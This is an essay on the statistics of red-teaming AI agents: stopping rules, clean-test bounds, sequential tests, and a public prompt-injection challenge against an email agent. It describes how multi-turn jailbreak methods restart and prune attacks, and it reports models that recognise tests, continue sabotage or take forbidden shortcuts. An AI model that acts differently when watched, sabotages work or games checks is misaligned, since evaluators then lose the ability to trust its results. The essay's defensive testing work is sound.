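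The same experiment shows that replaying an attack on a different model is a poor way to confirm it. Only 44 of 372 such replays succeeded, and the success rate depended heavily on the direction of transfer. Attacks found on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, while attacks found on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

### Giving up before the budget runs out

An attacker can abandon a hopeless conversation and start another within the same run. If the tester abandons the whole run, part of its budget goes unspent, and the attack might have succeeded with what was left. Recording that run as a failure can therefore make the measured success rate too low, but not too high.

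Suppose a tester with a budget of 200 attempts ends every run after 20 refusals in a row. Two agents both have a success rate of 1% per attempt. The first refuses whenever an attack fails, so nearly all its runs end by attempt 20, and the attacker breaks about 18% of scenarios. The second ignores the injected instructions and carries on with the user's task, so its runs never trigger the rule, and the attacker breaks 87% of scenarios. The agents are equally secure, but the stopping rule makes the first look far better.

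Attack programs use refusals more flexibly. *MT-JailBench* describes how Foot-in-the-Door searches for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and then rewrites the message or adds an intermediate step. ActorBreaker retries after a refusal and, if the whole conversation fails, starts again with a different angle. When *MT-JailBench* banned such restarts and cut the limit from 50 exchanges to ten, ActorBreaker's success rate on GPT-5 fell from 35.2% to 15.1%. Crescendo, which does not use restarts, stayed at about 24%. (Each attack's own judge scored these results.)

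Some attacks prune their search by dropping conversations or drafts with low scores. Pruning helps if it cuts a larger share of the cost than of the successes. If a program continues only the best three of ten drafts, and these produce 60% of the successes that all ten would have, it gets twice as many successes for the same money. But many multi-turn attacks begin with harmless questions, which score low, so a program that prunes after the first turn could drop them.

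A plateau is also weak evidence that an attacker has run out of ideas. When Jain and colleagues ran attacks against Opus 4.6, the success rate barely rose between the third and fifth attempts but almost doubled by the 15th. A tester who stopped at the plateau would have missed almost half of the successes.

Attackers who don't learn can also succeed late. Hughes and colleagues found that 53% to 71% of the successes against Claude and GPT models came within the first 100 of 10,000 attempts, compared with only 22% to 30% for the Gemini models. Giving up after 100 failures would therefore have missed at least 70% of the successes against Gemini.

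When an attacking model refuses to write an attack, the tester learns nothing about the agent, so the refusal should not count as a failed attempt. If the attacking model refuses 30% of the time, a log of 200 attempts contains 140 attacks. If each attack has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one attack succeeding is 76%, compared with 87% for 200 attacks.

The attacking model may also refuse entire scenarios. Suppose it refuses eight of 40 and succeeds in eight of the other 32. The success rate over all 40 could be anywhere from 20% to 40%. A tester who reports 25%, the rate over the 32, assumes that attacks would succeed equally often in the refused scenarios, which is doubtful if the model refuses the most harmful ones. The tester should try another attacking model on those eight.

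### Continuing failed attempts

When Wei and colleagues gave failed five-turn conversations up to five more turns, they compared three ways of continuing:

- Carry on from the end of the failed conversation.
- Go back to the turn with the highest score from the judge and keep all the messages up to that point.
- Go back to the same turn but keep only the effective horizon, the shortest series of final messages that still gets the same score.

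The table shows the average gain in success rate over six target models, and the final rate for one of them.

| Continue from | X-Teaming, average gain | ActorBreaker, average gain | X-Teaming on GPT-5.6 Luna, final rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the conversation | 8.8 points | 14.2 points | 22.0% |
| Best turn, full history | 10.5 points | 14.2 points | 25.1% |
| Best turn, shortened history | 17.4 points | 19.2 points | 33.9% |

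X-Teaming had succeeded on 13.8% of requests against Luna after the first five turns, so the best continuation more than doubled its success rate. Going back to the best turn helped little by itself. Most of the gain came from removing earlier messages, which suggests that old refusals and failed approaches in the context made later success harder.

Shortening the history takes extra messages that a comparison by turns leaves out, because the attacker has to replay several candidates to find the shortest series. If the best score came at turn four, trying the last one, two and three messages takes up to six extra messages before the continuation starts. Wei and colleagues present the method as a way to choose a better starting point, not to save queries.

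They did not compare these methods with starting a new conversation. As a rough upper limit, a second independent five-turn attempt would add an average of 17.5 points for X-Teaming and 15.6 for ActorBreaker if all requests were equally hard and the attacker learned nothing from its failures. The real gains would be lower because the remaining requests are harder.

For ActorBreaker, the shortened history beats this upper limit. For X-Teaming, the two are about equal, so the shortened history probably beats a fresh start there too. Continuing from the end of a failed X-Teaming conversation added only half as much and may well be worse than starting again. A tester with the budget for five more turns should therefore not automatically use them to continue the old conversation.

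### Recording the stops and checking the abandoned runs

The log should give a reason for every stop, since the reason determines how to count the run:

| Reason for the stop | What to do with the run |
|---|---|
| Success, confirmed by a second check | Count a success at that attempt |
| Budget used up | Count a failure at the full budget |
| False alarm from the judge | Resume at the next attempt |
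| Repeated refusals, low scores or a plateau | Mark as abandoned |
| Attacking model refused | Mark as untested and try another attacker |
| Crash or timeout | Repeat the run |

How faulty runs are scored can change a result considerably. In the contest that Jain and colleagues organised, the original scoring counted 838 runs with crashes, timeouts or similar faults as successes for the attacker, which gave an overall success rate of 23.2%. Without those runs, the rate was 19.6%, and the gap between the best and worst defences shrank from 44.7 to 26.5 points.

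The tester can estimate the effect of giving up early by continuing a random sample of the abandoned runs to the full budget. Suppose a test has 200 runs of up to 200 attempts each. Attackers succeed in 30 runs and use up the budget without success in 50, and the tester abandons the other 120 after 20 refusals. Counting the abandoned runs as failures gives a success rate of 15%.

The tester then picks 30 of the 120 at random and continues them with the refusal rule turned off. Each sampled run stands for four abandoned ones, so if six succeed, about 24 of the 120 would have succeeded. The corrected rate is (30 + 24)/200, or 27%. With only 30 sampled runs, a 95% interval is wide, from about 20% to 38%, but even its lower end is above the original 15%.

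At 20 cents an attempt, abandoning the 120 runs saved up to $4,320, and continuing the sample costs at most $1,080. The sample has to be random, because choosing the most promising runs would overstate the number of missed successes. The tester also has to save the attacker's memory when a run stops so that the run can resume later. Starting a new run instead would give the attacker another chance at the first 20 attempts, so it wouldn't show whether the abandoned run would have succeeded.

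If continuing the sampled runs produces many successes, the tester should raise or drop the refusal limit, then continue the other 90 runs.

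## What a test with no successful attack shows

When every run uses up its budget and no attack succeeds, the measured success rate is 0%, but the true rate may well be higher. An email assistant that forwards the private message in one attempt out of 1,000 will pass a 200-attempt test 82% of the time. The tester can still work out how high the true rate could plausibly be.

### The upper bound

Setting (1 − p)^n, the chance that n independent attempts all fail, equal to 5% and solving for n gives:

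n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a p of 1%, n is 298.1, so the tester needs 299 attempts, all of which fail. If the true success rate were 1% or more, the chance of all 299 failing would be at most 5%. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. This isn't quite a 95% probability, which would also depend on what the tester believed before the test.

Solving for p instead gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n unless n is very small. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

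| Clean attempts | Rate below (95% confidence) | Cost at 20 cents each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $2 |
| 100 | 3.0% | $20 |
| 299 | 1.0% | $60 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | $599 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | $5,991 |

A stranger who can send 140 emails in a week has less than a 5% chance of getting the private message only if the success rate per attempt is below 0.037%. According to the formula, supporting that claim takes 8,177 attempts without a success, which would cost about $1,640.

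The tester could also simulate whole weeks and count each one as a single trial. Showing that fewer than 5% of weeks end in a leak takes 59 simulated weeks without a leak, or 8,260 attempts. That is almost the same amount of work, but the result also holds for an attacker who learns during the week, as long as each simulated week starts afresh. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against counting an adaptive attacker's attempts separately, because an expert who makes 100 attempts, each based on the last, has completed only one trial.

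### A thousand attempts on one scenario or on a thousand

A thousand failed attacks in the private-message scenario put the attack success rate for that scenario below 0.3%. They provide no evidence about whether the stranger could make the assistant delete a calendar entry.

If one attack attempt is made on each of 1,000 scenarios and all of them fail, the test covers many goals but gives little evidence about a persistent attacker. If the scenarios are a random sample of the tasks that matter, the average success rate of a single attempt is below 0.3%. But if every scenario had a rate of 0.3%, an attacker with 1,000 attempts at each would succeed in about 95% of them.

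Most tests fall somewhere in between:

| Clean test of 1,000 attempts | What the test limits | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 scenario, 1,000 attempts | Success per attempt on that scenario | 0.3% |
| 40 scenarios, 25 attempts each | ASR@25 over similar scenarios | 7.2% |
| 1,000 scenarios, one attempt each | ASR@1 over similar scenarios | 0.3% |

The bound for 40 scenarios is so much weaker because a few scenarios could be easy to attack, and the tester might not have picked any of them. If 5% of all possible scenarios were that easy to attack, a random sample of 40 would include none of them 13% of the time.

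A tester who wants to limit the average rate per attempt in the 40-scenario test has to know how similar the results within a scenario tend to be. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of attempts by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of attempts per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between results on the same scenario. With 25 attempts per scenario and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 1,000 attempts are equivalent to about 294 independent ones and the bound rises from 0.3% to 1.0%. With a ρ of one, they are equivalent to only 40, and the bound is 7.2%. Kaur calls the correction rough. A bigger problem is that ρ can't be estimated from a test with no successful attacks, because the results don't vary. The tester has to use a value from a test in which some attacks succeeded or assume the worst case, a ρ of one.

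In Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 5 with its strongest safeguards, ten attempts on each of 129 scenarios all failed. If the 1,290 attempts are treated as independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt is 0.23%. If each scenario is counted once instead, the upper bound is 2.3% for ASR@10, the share of scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts succeeds. Even that bound assumes the 129 scenarios resemble the tasks users give the agent.

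### What 520 clean prompts are worth

Kaur uses the likelihood ratio to show whether the test could distinguish an unsafe agent from an acceptable one, which an upper bound does not show. The ratio is the probability of the result if the agent is unsafe divided by its probability if the agent is acceptable. A ratio of 0.1 cuts the odds that the agent is unsafe to a tenth of their previous value, while a ratio of one leaves them unchanged.

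Kaur's main example is a clean test with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Suppose an unsafe model responds harmfully to 0.1% of such prompts and an acceptable one to 0.05%. The ratio is:

0.999^520 / 0.9995^520 = 59.4% / 77.1% = 0.77

A tester who initially thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 44%, a change that hardly justifies running the test. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same 520 prompts give a likelihood ratio of 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%.

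The effect in the main example is small mostly because the test is small, not because the two rates are similar. Even if the acceptable model never responded harmfully, the ratio would be 0.59, because an unsafe model with a harmful response rate of 0.1% passes the test 59% of the time.

The required ratio depends on how much worse it would be to release an unsafe agent than to delay an acceptable one. If it would be 100 times worse, and the tester starts from even odds, the ratio should be at most 0.01. For an unsafe rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, reaching that ratio takes 915 clean attempts, or $183 at 20 cents each. For 0.1% and 0.05% it takes 9,204, and for 0.01% and 0.005% it takes 92,097, or about $18,400. Kaur also calculates that when the unsafe rate is below about one in 72,000 and the acceptable rate is half of it, even 100,000 clean attempts cannot halve the odds that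 the agent is unsafe. The tester then needs other evidence, such as a restriction on which addresses the assistant can write to.

Kaur compares an unsafe model that fails on 1% of prompts with an acceptable one that fails on 0.5%, and concludes that a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. Both results favour the acceptable model, so this doesn't mean that a clean result would outweigh a failure. The unsafe model should fail about five times in 520 prompts and the acceptable model two or three times, so a single failure is fewer than expected from either. If the acceptable rate is half the unsafe rate, a single failure in 520 prompts counts against the model only when the unsafe rate is below about 0.27%.

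### Attacks that separate weak agents from strong ones

Kaur extends the argument to any method of attack. Let q₁ be the chance that one run succeeds against an unsafe agent and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After n independent clean runs, the likelihood ratio is:

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

If an attacker breaks 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of acceptable ones, a single clean run gives a ratio of 0.11. Getting the same evidence from prompts that cause harm at rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would take about 4,400 of them. But if the attacker breaks 90% of unsafe agents and 85% of acceptable ones, a clean run gives only 0.67. The success rate against unsafe agents is the same in both cases, so that rate alone doesn't show how much a clean result is worth. (Kaur says that the evidence from these two attackers differs by two orders of magnitude, but the paper's own figures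 give a factor of about five per run.)

Kaur's rates are invented, but the results from Kurakin and colleagues allow a similar calculation. Suppose a tester makes one run on a randomly chosen scenario to help judge whether a new agent is about as weak as Gemini 3.8 Flash or about as strong as Gemini 4 Argon.

| Attacker and attempts per run | Success against 3.8 Flash | Success against Argon | Ratio after one clean run |
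|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 | 24% | 0% | 0.76 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 150 | 66% | 13% | 0.39 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 320 | 90% | 34% | 0.15 |

A clean run by the weakest attacker gives about as little evidence of security as Kaur's 520 prompts. A success by that attacker would be very strong evidence of weakness, because it never broke Argon, while a success by the strongest attacker would multiply the odds of weakness by only 2.6. A tester who hopes to show that an agent is secure should therefore use the strongest attacker available, even though it will also break more of the good agents.

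Kaur recommends measuring q₁ with a positive control, which means running the same attack on a model with a known weakness. For the email assistant, that model could be a copy without its security instructions. If the attacker breaks the copy in only 30% of runs, one clean run on the real assistant cannot bring the ratio below 0.70, and it takes at least nine clean runs to bring it below 0.05. Measuring q₀ is harder because the tester would need an agent already known to be acceptable.

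### Predicting the next clean period

Software engineers faced the same problem with systems that must almost never fail. Their tests often ended without a failure, and they wanted to know how long the system would keep working.

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, answer this with Bayesian statistics. If the tester begins by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after n clean attempts the chance that the next m are also clean is:

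(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 299 clean attempts on the email assistant, the chance of another 299 without a success is therefore only about 50%. For a 95% chance of surviving the next m attempts, the test has to be about 19 times as long as m. A week of 140 emails requires 2,659 clean attempts. (The 8,177 attempts calculated earlier support the stronger claim of 95% confidence that the weekly risk is below 5%, while the prediction averages over all the rates that are still possible.)

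The rule requires 1.9 million clean attempts, costing $380,000, for a planted web page that 100,000 agents will read. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds are "relatively modest".

### Testing again after a failure

Littlewood and Wright were mainly interested in what should happen after a test produces a failure. Their example was software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The utility wanted 99% confidence that the software would fail in fewer than one in 1,000 emergencies, which requires 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. If the software failed during the test, engineers would fix the fault, and someone would have to decide how long the next test should be.

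One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. This ignores the failure, which suggests that the software may contain more faults. The proposal seems cautious because it also ignores the clean results before the failure. But a developer who can restart the same test after every failure will eventually pass it, even with poor software.

Littlewood and Wright instead count all the trials since testing began. With one failure, the total needed rises from 4,603 to 6,636. The repaired software therefore has to pass another 5,636 trials if the failure comes at trial 1,000, which is more than in the original test, but only 2,636 if it comes at trial 4,000.

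To show with 95% confidence that attacks on the email assistant succeed less than 1% of the time, a tester needs 299 attempts with no success or 473 with one. If the stranger gets the message at attempt 50 and the developer repairs the weakness, the tester should require 423 more attempts, all without success. If the success comes at attempt 250, the tester needs only 223 more.

Littlewood and Wright prefer a stricter rule based on predicted performance. If the agent must have a 95% chance of resisting all of the next 140 emails, one successful attack raises the required total from 2,659 attempts to about 5,390. The retest is therefore longer than the original test, no matter when the attack succeeded. This rule seems better for an agent whose mistakes nobody can undo.

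Both rules assume that the repair makes the system no worse, which Littlewood and Wright admit is not conservative enough. The assumption is doubtful for an agent, since retraining or a new system prompt can change its behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend. A reactor test also has a big advantage over a test of an agent, because engineers can simulate emergencies in the proportions they expect in real use, and those emergencies don't adapt to the safety system the way attackers adapt to an agent's defences.

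### Behaviours that appear only once

Besides showing that no attack succeeded, the test log records what the agent did instead. Rare behaviours in the log can suggest that the tester hasn't yet seen everything the agent might do.

Researchers use this idea in fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, define residual risk as the probability that the next input triggers a bug when none has appeared so far. The usual estimate, called Good–Turing, is:

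number of behaviours seen exactly once / number of tests

The share of tests whose behaviour occurred only once estimates how often one more test would show something new. This is because a test's behaviour would have been new, had that test come last, only if no other test showed it. A bug would be something new, but most new behaviours are harmless, so the estimate is usually higher than the risk of a bug.

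Suppose a tester sorts 1,000 failed attacks on the email assistant by what it did:

| Behaviour | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ignored the instructions | 810 |
| Warned the user | 150 |
| Repeated the instructions in its summary | 36 |
| Searched for the private message, then stopped | 1 |
| Wrote a draft to the attacker, then deleted it | 1 |
| Asked the user for permission to forward the message | 1 |
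| Sent the attacker an empty email | 1 |

Four behaviours occurred once, so the chance that the next attempt shows a new behaviour is about 4/1,000, or 0.4%. Those four attempts are worth reading because some of them came close to a leak. The categories must be fine enough that a successful attack would count as new. If the tester had put every email to the attacker in one category, a leak could have been counted as a behaviour already seen.

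If no behaviour were seen exactly once, the estimate would be zero, which is too optimistic. The upper bound from 1,000 attempts without a successful attack would still be 0.3%, so a cautious tester should report both figures.

The simple estimate can also be much too high when one test produces several new behaviours at once. In a hypothetical program that Lee and Böhme describe, four parts of the code have each been reached by only one test after 99 tests. The hundredth test follows a long new path, which raises the number of such parts to 1,021 and the estimate from 0.04 to 10.21, though a probability cannot exceed 1. They therefore count the tests that reached at least one such part, which gives 3 out of 100. On eight real programs, the median error of this version was a fifth of the original's. A tester should likewise count the attempts that produced at least one unique behaviour, since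 an agent may call three unfamiliar tools in a single attempt.

Both versions assume that every test comes from the same fixed source. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme and Liyanage (2021) examine fuzzers that learn from earlier results, so their chance of finding a particular error rises during the campaign. An engineer who stops when the estimated risk looks low enough may need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk. The same would apply to an attacker who learns between attempts, so the simple Good–Turing estimate is safest for attacks written in advance.

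### A stronger attacker or a suspicious agent

Every bound above applies only to the attacker tested. The early version of Shade failed in all 200 attempts per scenario against Claude Opus 4.5, which put its success rate in each scenario below 1.5%. That bound did not cover the stronger version that followed.

The agent may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests of unreleased models. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes in one of these tests.

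Suppose, as a worst case, that the email assistant suspects a test in 96% of attempts and resists every attack when it does. An attack can then succeed only in the other 4%. After 299 clean attempts, the success rate against an unsuspecting assistant could still be as high as 25%, instead of 1%.

The effect is worse if the assistant recognises the test as a whole. Let s be the chance that it does and behaves safely throughout. An unsafe assistant then passes n attempts with probability:

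s + (1 − s) × (1 − p)^n

With an s of 20% and a p of 1%, the probability is 24% after 299 attempts and 20% after 3,000, and further attempts cannot lower it below 20%. Kaur similarly argues that if one decision by the model determines all its responses, additional responses provide little information beyond that decision.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does, and the evidence on whether its behavior changes is mixed. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema notes that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how these choices changed the results.

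*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that added a line telling the model its environment was part of a benchmark. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of attempts, down from 34%, while Fable 5.1 did so in 53%, down from 57%. The experiment used one artificial environment, and peralice calls the result tentative. It also measured shortcut-taking, which is a different weakness from obeying an injected instruction.

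Agents can also look less safe in evaluations than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but describing the evaluation's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. So a tester can't assume that an agent that suspects it is being tested will look safer than it is.

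In one set of tests by AISI, Claude Opus 4.7 never continued an act of sabotage that was already under way, while Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time. AISI advises caution in interpreting these results, including the zero, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and the tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour.

A tester can check whether announcing a test changes the assistant's behaviour by running the same attacks with and without a line that announces one. If no attack succeeds in either version, the comparison can't show a difference in success rate. The tester then needs an attack that sometimes works, or another behaviour that varies, such as how often the assistant warns its user.

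### Six thousand failed emails

A public challenge in 2026 tested a real agent similar to the email assistant. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 that read incoming mail and had access to a file of secrets. A prompt of about 15 lines told it never to reveal the file. Irarrázaval published the agent's email address and invited people to extract the secrets. According to *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026), 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded.

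The upper bound depends on what counts as a trial:

| Trials counted | Number | Rate below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 6,000 | 0.05% |
| People | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| Emails before the agent noted a likely exercise | About 500 | 0.6% |

The first row is valid only if the 6,000 attempts were independent, and they were not. The agent had a memory, and after a few hundred attacks it began to skip emails that looked like injections, so Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Some people also sent many versions of one idea, and one person sent 20 in four minutes. Counting people instead of attempts avoids this repetition, but it gives someone who sent a single joke the same weight as an expert who worked for hours.

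The last row takes into account that the agent may have suspected a test. Around email 500, it wrote in its memory that the volume of email suggested "a coordinated security exercise". An assistant that receives one malicious email among a hundred ordinary ones would not have that clue. The later emails are still some evidence, but they mostly show how the agent behaves when it expects an attack.

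The challenge also covered only one goal and mostly single messages. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous than someone who sends 20 variations at once. Irarrázaval wanted to let the agent reply to every email but could not afford it.

Irarrázaval would also have liked to test weaker models, which would have provided a positive control. The contest by Abdelnabi and colleagues offers a rough substitute. In its main phase, about 0.8% of emails fully succeeded against older models, many of which had defences. At that rate, 6,000 emails would have produced about 48 successes, so the absence of any is good evidence that this agent resists ordinary attempts better than those assistants did. The comparison favours the newer agent somewhat, because participants in the earlier contest got feedback on each email.

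Willison takes the result as a sign that developers' training against injections is working, but still advises against using an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage. The numbers support that advice, since even at the most favourable bound of 0.05%, an assistant that received 100,000 malicious emails could leak its secrets up to 50 times.

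## Stopping a campaign as evidence comes in

The bounds for a clean test assume that the tester chose the number of attempts beforehand. But testers often check the results as they arrive and stop once the answer seems clear. This can save a lot of money, but it makes wrong conclusions more likely unless the stopping rule accounts for the repeated checks.

### Repeated looks

As before, 299 attempts with no successes, or 473 with one, are enough to claim with 95% confidence that attacks on the email assistant succeed less than 1% of the time. With two successes, the claim requires 628 attempts. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the assistant has about a 5% chance of passing any one of these tests.

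Now suppose the tester plans 299 attempts, sees one success and extends the test to 473. After a second success, the tester extends it again to 628. The assistant then has three chances to pass, and the probability that it passes at least once is 9.3%.

The same thing happens when a tester repeats an ordinary significance test on growing data. If there is no real effect and the looks are equally spaced, the chance of at least one result below the usual 5% threshold is:

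| Looks | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

Five independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive 23% of the time. Five looks at the same growing dataset give a lower rate because each look includes the data from the earlier ones. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) simulated 10,000 comparisons of two equally good systems, checking an ordinary 95% interval after every batch and stopping as soon as the first system seemed better. That happened in 16.4% of the simulations, compared with the 2.5% expected from a single planned check. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tester who never stops checking is certain to get a false positive eventually.

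### Wald's test

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a test that allows a check after every observation. The tester chooses two success rates to tell apart, such as 1% for a safe assistant and 5% for an unsafe one, and keeps a running total of the evidence. Each attempt adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio that Kaur uses for clean tests:

- A successful attack adds ln(0.05/0.01), or 1.609.
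- A failed attack adds ln(0.95/0.99), or −0.041.

Let α be the acceptable chance of calling a safe assistant unsafe, and β the acceptable chance of calling an unsafe one safe. The test ends with "unsafe" when the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and with "safe" when it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). If α and β are both 5%, the boundaries are 2.944 and −2.944.

If every attack fails, the total crosses the lower boundary at attempt 72, and the test ends as safe. A single success has to be offset by 39 more failures. The following test ends as unsafe:

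| Attempts | Result | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | 11 failures | −0.454 |
| 12 | Success | 1.156 |
| 13 to 30 | 18 failures | 0.413 |
| 31 | Success | 2.023 |
| 32 to 43 | 12 failures | 1.528 |
| 44 | Success | 3.137 |

A test with a fixed number of attempts needs 181 to keep both error rates below 5%. Wald's test takes about 110 on average if the true success rate is 1% and about 80 if it is 5%. The chance of wrongly classifying the 1% assistant as unsafe is closer to 3% than 5%, because each success raises the total so much that the total usually overshoots the upper boundary when it crosses it.

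The test takes longest when the true rate lies between the two chosen ones. At 2.5%, the total has no tendency to rise or fall, so the test takes about 160 attempts on average and can end either way. Some tests last much longer, so the tester should set a maximum in advance and report the result as undecided if the test reaches it.

"Safe" here means only that the evidence favours 1% over 5%. After 72 failed attempts in a row, the ordinary 95% upper bound on the rate is still 4.1%, so the result does not show that the rate is below 1%. Lower rates also take far more attempts to tell apart. With 0.1% as the safe rate and 0.5% as the unsafe one, the test needs 734 failed attempts in a row to reach a "safe" result.

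### A few planned looks

Checking after every attempt is impractical when people have to judge the results. A group-sequential design allows a few checks, fixed in advance, and makes each one stricter so that the total error stays at 5%. Medical researchers have long used such designs in clinical trials. Hait cites the two classic versions, by Pocock (1977) and by O'Brien and Fleming (1979).

For a campaign of 1,000 attempts with a look after every 200, the significance thresholds are:

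| Look | Attempts so far | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 400 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 600 | 1.6% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 800 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.6% | 4.1% |

Pocock's version makes it easier to stop early, but it needs a maximum sample size about 23% larger than a test with one look to have the same 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The O'Brien–Fleming version needs only about 3% more. It seems better for a tester who expects to use most of the budget and wants to stop early only if the agent does very badly.

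These thresholds rely on a normal approximation, which fails when there are too few successes. With two or three successes in 1,000 attempts, the tester has to calculate the error from exact binomial probabilities. The design also gives no guarantee if the tester adds a sixth look because the fifth was disappointing.

### Betting against a claim

A tester who cannot commit to a schedule needs an anytime-valid method, whose guarantee holds no matter when the tester stops. Zhou and colleagues explain these methods as a betting game. The tester starts with one unit of money and bets against a claim, such as "attacks succeed at most 1% of the time". If the claim is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large gain is evidence against the claim.

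Wald's running total can serve as such a bet once the logarithms are removed. Each successful attack multiplies the tester's money by 5, and each failure multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is:

0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1

The bet is therefore fair at a rate of 1% and loses money on average at any lower rate. Statisticians call the amount of money an e-value, and its path over time an e-process. If the claim is true, the chance that one unit ever grows to 1/α is at most α. With α at 5%, the tester can reject the claim as soon as one unit has become 20. In the test that ended with a verdict of unsafe, the three successes and 41 failures turned one unit into 23.

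To support a safety claim, the tester bets against the opposite claim, that the rate is 1% or more. One suitable bet multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99 after a failure and by 0.1 after a success. The table compares the number of attempts it needs with tests whose length the tester fixed in advance:

| Successes | Attempts, length fixed in advance | Attempts, anytime-valid | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
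| 0 | 299 | 332 | 11% |
| 1 | 473 | 587 | 24% |
| 2 | 628 | 842 | 34% |

At 20 cents an attempt, being able to stop at any time adds $7 to the cost if no attack succeeds and $43 if two do. It also lets the tester extend the test after a success without raising the error rate above 5%. The tester could instead bet everything on each attack failing and reach a conclusion after 299 attempts without a success, but a single success would permanently reduce the betting money to zero.

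### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each attempt, with at least a 95% probability that every interval contains the true rate. The tester can construct one by starting with $1 to bet against each possible rate and keeping the rates for which the money has not yet reached $20.

Hait gives a simple formula for outcomes between −1 and 1. For success rates, which lie between 0 and 1, the interval is half as wide. After n attempts, it extends on either side of the observed rate by:

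√[(n + ρ) × ln((n + ρ) / (ρ × α²))] / (2n)

The tester chooses the constant ρ in advance, and it determines the sample size at which the interval is relatively narrow. With ρ at 200, α at 5% and n at 1,000, the formula gives a margin of 4.8 percentage points on either side of the observed rate. If 120 of the 1,000 attacks succeeded, the interval runs from 7.2% to 16.8%.

An ordinary 95% interval would be about 10% to 14%. The tester would need about 6,100 attempts to narrow the confidence sequence to two percentage points either side. An interval for a fixed number of attempts that makes the same worst-case assumption about the variance would need about 4,600, so being able to stop at any time adds roughly a third. The rest of the increase over the ordinary interval comes from the variance assumption. Hait found the same effect in simulations of comparisons between two systems, where a method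 that estimates the variance cut the median length of the best design from 7,980 comparisons to 4,520.

A tester who expects few successes is better off with a bet designed for low rates than with the simple formula. After 299 attempts without a success, the formula gives an upper limit of 9.8% on the success rate, while the bet against a 1% rate is already close to its target.

### Whether the stopping rule should matter

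Bayesians hold that checking the results repeatedly during a test requires no correction. They start with a prior, a distribution that describes which success rates are plausible before the test, and update it with the data. If c of n attempts succeeded, the data affect the update only through p^c × (1 − p)^(n − c), the probability of those results at success rate p. This probability is the same whether the tester planned n attempts in advance or decided to stop along the way, so the updated distribution, the posterior, is the same too. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gives this as a key reason for using Bayesian methods to decide when an evaluation can end.

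Bayesians and frequentists disagree about the tester who extended the test from 299 attempts to 473 and then 628. If all rates were equally plausible beforehand, the posterior probability that the rate is below 1% is about 95% at each of the three stopping points, so a Bayesian sees nothing wrong with the extensions. A frequentist objects that, with these extensions, an assistant with a true rate of 1% passes 9.3% of the time.

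Both calculations are correct. If the rates of the agents tested follow the prior, at most about 5% of those that pass will have a rate above 1%, however often the tester extends the test. But a developer who adjusts an agent until it barely passes will submit many borderline cases, and the prior will no longer match the agents being tested. The Bayesian answer seems good enough for a team deciding how to spend its own budget. A published safety claim has to convince people with different priors, so a limit on the error that holds at every possible rate is more useful there.

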